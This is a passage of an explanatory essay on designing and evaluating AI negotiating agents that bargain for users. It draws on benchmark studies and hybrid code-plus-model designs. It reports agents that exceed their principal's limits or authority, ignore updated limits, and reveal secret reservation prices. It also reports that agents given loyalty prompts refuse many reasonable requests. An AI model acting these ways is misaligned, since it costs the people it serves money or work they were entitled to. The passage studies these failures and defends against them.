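The study didn't assign good or bad negotiations at random. A cheerful person may rate both the talks and the job highly, and a friendly employer may be pleasant both to bargain with and to work for. People also get used to a salary and compare it with their colleagues' pay, so a survey after a year may not detect the value of an extra few thousand that they would still be sorry to lose. The study therefore doesn't show that pay is unimportant or that an agent should aim for pleasant feelings.

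The result suggests that the relationship should be one of the issues when the two sides will go on dealing with each other. Our tenant will depend on the landlord for repairs for as long as they live in the flat. An agent could ask, "Would you pay 20 pounds a month more to avoid pushing the landlord to the limit?" If the tenant says yes, the agent can stop haggling once the remaining gain is less than 20 pounds a month. Someone buying a second-hand bicycle from a stranger will usually say no.

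Satisfaction with a deal doesn't show that the agent had the right values. In Project Deal, people whose agents got them worse prices were about as satisfied as the rest. Someone who never learns what else was available has little to compare the deal with, and may be very happy with a poor one.

### Checks a builder can run

A better check is to test the utility function on choices that weren't used to fit it. The builder asks a tenant to pick the better deal in each of, say, 20 pairs, fits the function to ten of the choices, and uses it to predict the other ten. Guessing would get eight or more right only about 5.5% of the time, so a score of eight is decent evidence that the function captures some of the tenant's preferences. The deals in each pair need to be close in appeal, because any function can predict that a tenant prefers a rent of 900 pounds to one of 1,200 for the same flat. The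 builder can also repeat the test with equal weights on every issue. If equal weights predict nearly as well, the questions about weights have added little.

No utility function will predict every choice, because people contradict themselves. To measure how often they do, the builder can repeat some of the pairs later in the session. If a tenant picks the deal they like less 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. So when a tenant repeats 82% of their choices, even a perfect utility function would be expected to match only about 90% of their answers, and a builder whose function matches 88% can expect to gain only about two percentage points from better weights.

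Repeating a few questions after a longer delay tests whether the values last. A builder could ask a group of users before the talks, straight after them, and again a week later. A second group should answer at the same times without seeing any offers, because preferences may change over a week for reasons unrelated to bargaining. If only the first group's answers change, and they shift toward what the other side offered, the offers are the likely cause. If those answers have shifted back a week later, the agent should probably give more weight to what people say away from the talks.

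The last check uses finished deals. After the talks end, but before the user learns the result, the software asks them to rank a shuffled list of the deal the agent reached, the best offers it refused, one or two offers it could have proposed, and "no deal". The software hides the result until then because people tend to defend a deal once they know it is theirs. If the user ranks a refused offer above the agreed deal, a weight is probably wrong or an issue is missing from the list. If they rank "no deal" above it, the reservation value is wrong, and the agent has signed a deal the user would rather not have. A real tenant's agent should therefore ask for this ranking while the landlord's final offer is still open.

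## Whether the agent bargains by the values it was given

A tenant can state their weights correctly, stand by them, and still get the wrong flat because the agent didn't use them. Suppose the agent accepts offer B (900 pounds for 6 months) when the tenant would have preferred offer A (1,050 pounds for 12). This could be a *valuation error*, where the agent recorded too much weight for rent, so B scored higher. It could also be an *execution error*, where the agent had the right weights but took B anyway, perhaps because the landlord said the offer would expire that evening. The lease looks the same in both cases, but asking the tenant more questions would help only with a valuation error.

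Researchers can isolate execution errors by assigning the payoffs. If the agent's instructions contain the correct values, a bad deal can't come from misunderstanding the principal, but it can still come from ignorance about the other side. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, separate these causes. Their agents haggle over a price with a program whose limit, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the agent but known to the researchers. The same negotiation can then run three times. The agent first works alone, then receives the best possible probabilities for the hidden facts, and finally receives the facts themselves. If *U*\* is the payoff of the best strategy the researchers can compute, the agent's shortfall splits into three parts:

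$$U^*-U_{\text{alone}}=\underbrace{(U_{\text{odds}}-U_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{inference}}+\underbrace{(U_{\text{facts}}-U_{\text{odds}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{(U^*-U_{\text{facts}})}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the best strategy gains a bicycle buyer 60 pounds on average, and an agent gains 30 alone, 35 when given the probabilities and 45 when given the facts. Poor inference then costs the buyer 5 pounds and unavoidable uncertainty costs 10. The other 15 pounds are lost to poor execution, because the agent paid too much even when it knew both sides' limits. Among the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the strongest closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won, so a high deal rate is weak evidence that an agent is using its principal's values.

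### Knowing what the other side wants

When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent that knows both sides' priorities should concede on those that matter little to its principal and ask for something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. The researchers drew each side's weights at random, varied which side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations per condition. In the table, 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

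| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain was more than three times its standard error, and it was almost identical when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance.

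The agents' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, so it could push on those. But when agents conceded something the other side wanted, they usually got nothing in return on their own priorities. Where the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't. This is like our tenant's agent giving up the 12-month lease, worth 240 pounds a month, without asking for a lower rent.

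The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on either side's weight for price. With an agent like this, correcting the tenant's rent weight from 0.60 to 0.40 might hardly change the deal.

Part of this result may be a valuation error. The preference list in each agent's instructions sorted the terms into "critical", "important" and "flexible" and gave a direction for each, but no weights, so two buyers with quite different price weights could get the same instructions about price. The instructions also stressed the importance of making a deal, which may have encouraged the sellers to concede. Repeating the experiment with exact weights in the prompt would show how much of the problem comes from the agents themselves.

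Cosentino and colleagues tested a simple remedy. Before each offer, the agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one case, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the allowance to $5,000, which defeated the purpose of the buyer's offer even though each package made sense on its own.

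### Accepting deals that lose money

Refusing a deal that is worse than no deal should be easier than finding good trades. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests this in a supply chain, where a buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and retails for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and both sides get 0 if they make no deal. The researchers gave the agents all the payoff formulas, told them to reject any deal that would leave them with a loss, and compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and both update their beliefs sensibly after every offer.

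The main experiment had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate against copies of themselves.

| Model tier | Share of possible surplus achieved | Average rounds | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | – |

Most of the losing deals came from buyers who paid more than they could expect to earn. If units sell for $60 each and monthly demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a buyer who orders 40 will sell only about 36 on average, because it has no extra units to sell in a good month to make up for a bad one. Its expected revenue is about $2,160. An agent that multiplies 40 by $60 gets $2,400 and could agree to pay $2,200, for an expected loss of about $40.

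Two older models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these deals. Stronger models largely avoid them, at least when they have the exact formula. A firm that uses a cheap model can have ordinary software check the profit before the agent signs.

Even the strong models only partly acted on another value in their instructions, the cost of delay. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, its equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but it got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, its equilibrium share was 91%, but it got 71%. Both results were closer to an even split than the equilibrium was, which helps an impatient principal and hurts a patient one.

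Buyers whose true patience was 0.9 (a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now) earned more on average with five of the nine models when the instructions gave a lower figure. Sellers with the same patience did best with the true figure on every model. The gains for buyers are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of three settings using the same data they used to measure the gains. Still, a false value can work better than a true one when an agent makes execution errors. A developer who adjusts values this way should store the principal's real ones separately, since the adjustment may be wrong for the next model.

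### What a revealed limit costs

An agent can stay within its principal's limit and still get a worse deal by revealing that limit to the other side. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 380 pounds for a bicycle that its owner would sell for 300. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might agree on 340, and the buyer gains 40. If the agent writes, "My client can't go above 380," the owner can ask for 380 and wait. Buying at that price is no worse for the buyer than going without, so the agent accepts, and the owner gets the 40 pounds the buyer could have gained.

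Better elicitation makes it more expensive for the agent to reveal its limit. Suppose the buyer first typed "about 350", and careful questions then established the true limit of 380 pounds. With the exact figure, the agent can buy from an owner who won't go below 370, for a gain of up to 10 pounds. But if the agent reveals its limit to an owner who would take 300, the owner can charge the full limit. The buyer then gains nothing if the agent was given the exact figure, compared with 30 pounds if it was given the rough one.

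*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake. The benchmark combines 252 consumer situations, such as refunds, medical bills and rent renewals, with seven tactics used by the other side, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The agent's instructions include a limit it must never break and a range in which it must ask before agreeing. They may also list facts to keep private and documents it needs permission to share. Liu counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* only if the agent reaches the right outcome (including no deal when no acceptable one exists) without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing a secret.

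The other side is a program that follows fixed rules. If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and holds to it. The table shows six of the agents that Liu ran on 1,435 of the scenarios. Surplus is 0 for a deal at the limit and 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could get.

| Agent | Faithful success | Surplus | Reveals the limit | Breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
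| Rule-based | 92% | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| Rule-based, plus one sentence stating its limit | 0% | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 0.32 | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 0.16 | 33% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 0.12 | 18% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | −0.01 | 80% | 3% |

Across the 17 open-weight language models, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, and agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one billing dispute, the other side had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but threatened a complaint unless it got a deal "at or above $145", and the credit ended up at $145. Across all agreements, 48% involved at least one breach, so a person who knew only that the agent had reached a deal would know little about how well it had served them.

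An agent can keep its limit secret and still bargain poorly. Gemma-4-26B-A4B almost never revealed its limit and made deals as often as the rule-based agent, but it won less than half as much surplus. Agents also sometimes failed to follow changed instructions. In 30% of the situations the principal tightened the limit during the talks, and 13% of the agreements made after such a change met the old limit but not the new one. Much of the work on elicitation recommends that an agent ask its principal again during the talks, but this doesn't help if the agent keeps bargaining from the old answer.

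Disclosure does about as much harm as possible against Liu's program. Liu notes that real language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, and cites *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where some agents received the other side's exact reservation price. The car sellers who gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities fit the same pattern. A principal may lose less than the whole surplus by leaking information to such an opponent, but can't count on facing one. The results may also understate what current agents can do, because Liu tested no proprietary models and switched off extended reasoning or kept it low.

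### Training agents to protect their principal

Telling an agent to keep secrets can make it unhelpful. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote a prompt with seven rules on loyalty. One rule is never to name the principal's limit, even as an offer. They found that agents that leaked less also refused more of their principal's reasonable requests. When Liu gave the same prompt to Qwen3.5-9B, the share of negotiations with a disclosure fell from 54% to 35%, but the deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and faithful success fell from 30% to 23%.

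Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, changed the model itself. During training, an agent writes a reply to someone who is probing for information. A second model, which can't see the principal's private facts, tries to reconstruct them from the reply. The reward is

$$R = U - 0.5\,L$$

where *U* is how far the reply advances the principal's task and *L* is the share of private information the second model recovered, with more damaging facts counting for more. Both run from 0 to 1. A refusal that achieves nothing scores 0, so the agent can't succeed by staying silent.

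| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Without this training, the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. More than 80% of the reduction remained when Huang and colleagues tested two of the trained models against an opponent not used in training. The agents also didn't replace leaks with lies, since false or misleading statements stayed at or below 3.1% of replies.

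These gains are some evidence against the idea that an agent can leak less only by refusing more. On Li and Shi's own test, training reduced the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B failed its principal from 41.7% to 12.0%. But nearly all of that improvement came from refusing fewer legitimate requests, and leaks fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%. The original model was also weak enough that it could improve on both measures.

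The reward may penalize leaks too lightly for bargaining, where revealing a reservation value can cost the principal the whole surplus. A reply rated fully useful that reveals everything scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a discreet reply rated one third useful scores 0.33. Huang and colleagues measured leakage in single replies, not the prices that agents agreed over a whole negotiation. Their results show that training can make agents more discreet, but not how much money this saves the principal.

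### Letting code handle the numbers

Classical negotiation agents avoid many execution errors because a program calculates every offer. As *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out, such agents have an explicit utility function, while a language model's is often only implicit in its prompt. One well-known rule, which Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998, sets a buyer's offer by the time that has passed:

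$$\text{offer}(t)=\text{start}+t^{1/\beta}\,(\text{end}-\text{start})$$

Here *t* runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the deadline. If the bicycle buyer's agent starts at 300 pounds and ends at 380, its offer at the halfway point is 340 when β is 1, 320 when β is 0.5, and 357 when β is 2. The agent accepts once the owner's price is no higher than its own next offer. Pressure and flattery don't change these numbers, but the agent can't explain an offer or respond to a remark about a worn chain.

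In hybrid designs, code chooses the move and a language model writes the message. He et al. (2018) separated strategy from wording in this way. *FishBargain* (2025) divides the work similarly for people selling second-hand goods on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. One part of the system chooses an action, another picks a price using the seller's minimum and the buyer's latest offer, and a language model writes the reply.

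Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested this hybrid approach for brokers who hire truckers. In simulations, their formula reached deals about as often as a language model that set its own prices, and saved about as much money. The comparison model was fairly small, with 20 billion parameters, and they negotiated only over price. There is therefore little evidence that the hybrid bargains better, but it is cheap to run, predictable and easy to audit.

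A lighter design lets the language model choose the offers but requires it to calculate its utility before each one. The prompt in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this and also sets hard limits. Code can add a further check. When Liu added one on binding steps to Qwen3.5-9B, it eliminated deals that broke the limit but not disclosures, because it didn't cover the messages. Faithful success rose only from 30% to 33%, which could be chance.

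It is safer to keep the limit out of the language model's prompt. If the code sends only the instruction "offer 340", the model can't repeat the limit of 380. The offers can still reveal the limit, though. If the agent raises its offer by 8 pounds in each of ten rounds, an owner who sees 308 and then 316, and knows the deadline, can work out that the last offer will be 380. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding calibrated randomness to the offers. This made attempts to infer the private limit 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. A simpler precaution is to aim for a target below the limit, as Nguyen and colleagues do, so that an owner who extends the pattern can work out only the target.

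The agent's code must also handle changes in the principal's values. Suppose a buyer's agent has moved from 300 to 340 on a straight path to 380, and the buyer then lowers the end point to 350. Recalculating from the start would give an offer of 325, and withdrawing the earlier offer would look like bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues' method instead continues from 340, which is four fifths of the way along the new path. If the new end point is below 340, their broker repeats its last offer. That is reasonable if the end point is only a target, but if the buyer's actual limit has fallen to 330, the agent should withdraw the offer, because buying at 340 would now be a loss.

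When a negotiation covers several issues, a check against the reservation value catches only the worst mistakes. If the tenant has another flat worth 0.41, the code will block offer B at 0.40. But it will let the agent drop from 1,000 pounds for 12 months, furnished (0.87), to the same deal unfurnished (0.59), which gives up something worth 210 pounds a month to the tenant and gets nothing in return. A stricter program would set a minimum score for each round and lower it slowly, as the price formula does. At a score of about 0.6, it could offer the landlord a choice between 1,000 pounds unfurnished and 1,200 furnished, both for 12 months. The tenant likes the two almost equally, so the landlord can pick whichever is cheaper to provide, and the agent doesn't have to guess.

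A hybrid follows a wrong utility function as reliably as a right one, so the language model should be able to stop the code and ask the tenant when a high-scoring offer conflicts with something the tenant wrote. It shouldn't be able to change the score, because the landlord could then persuade it to do so through messages.
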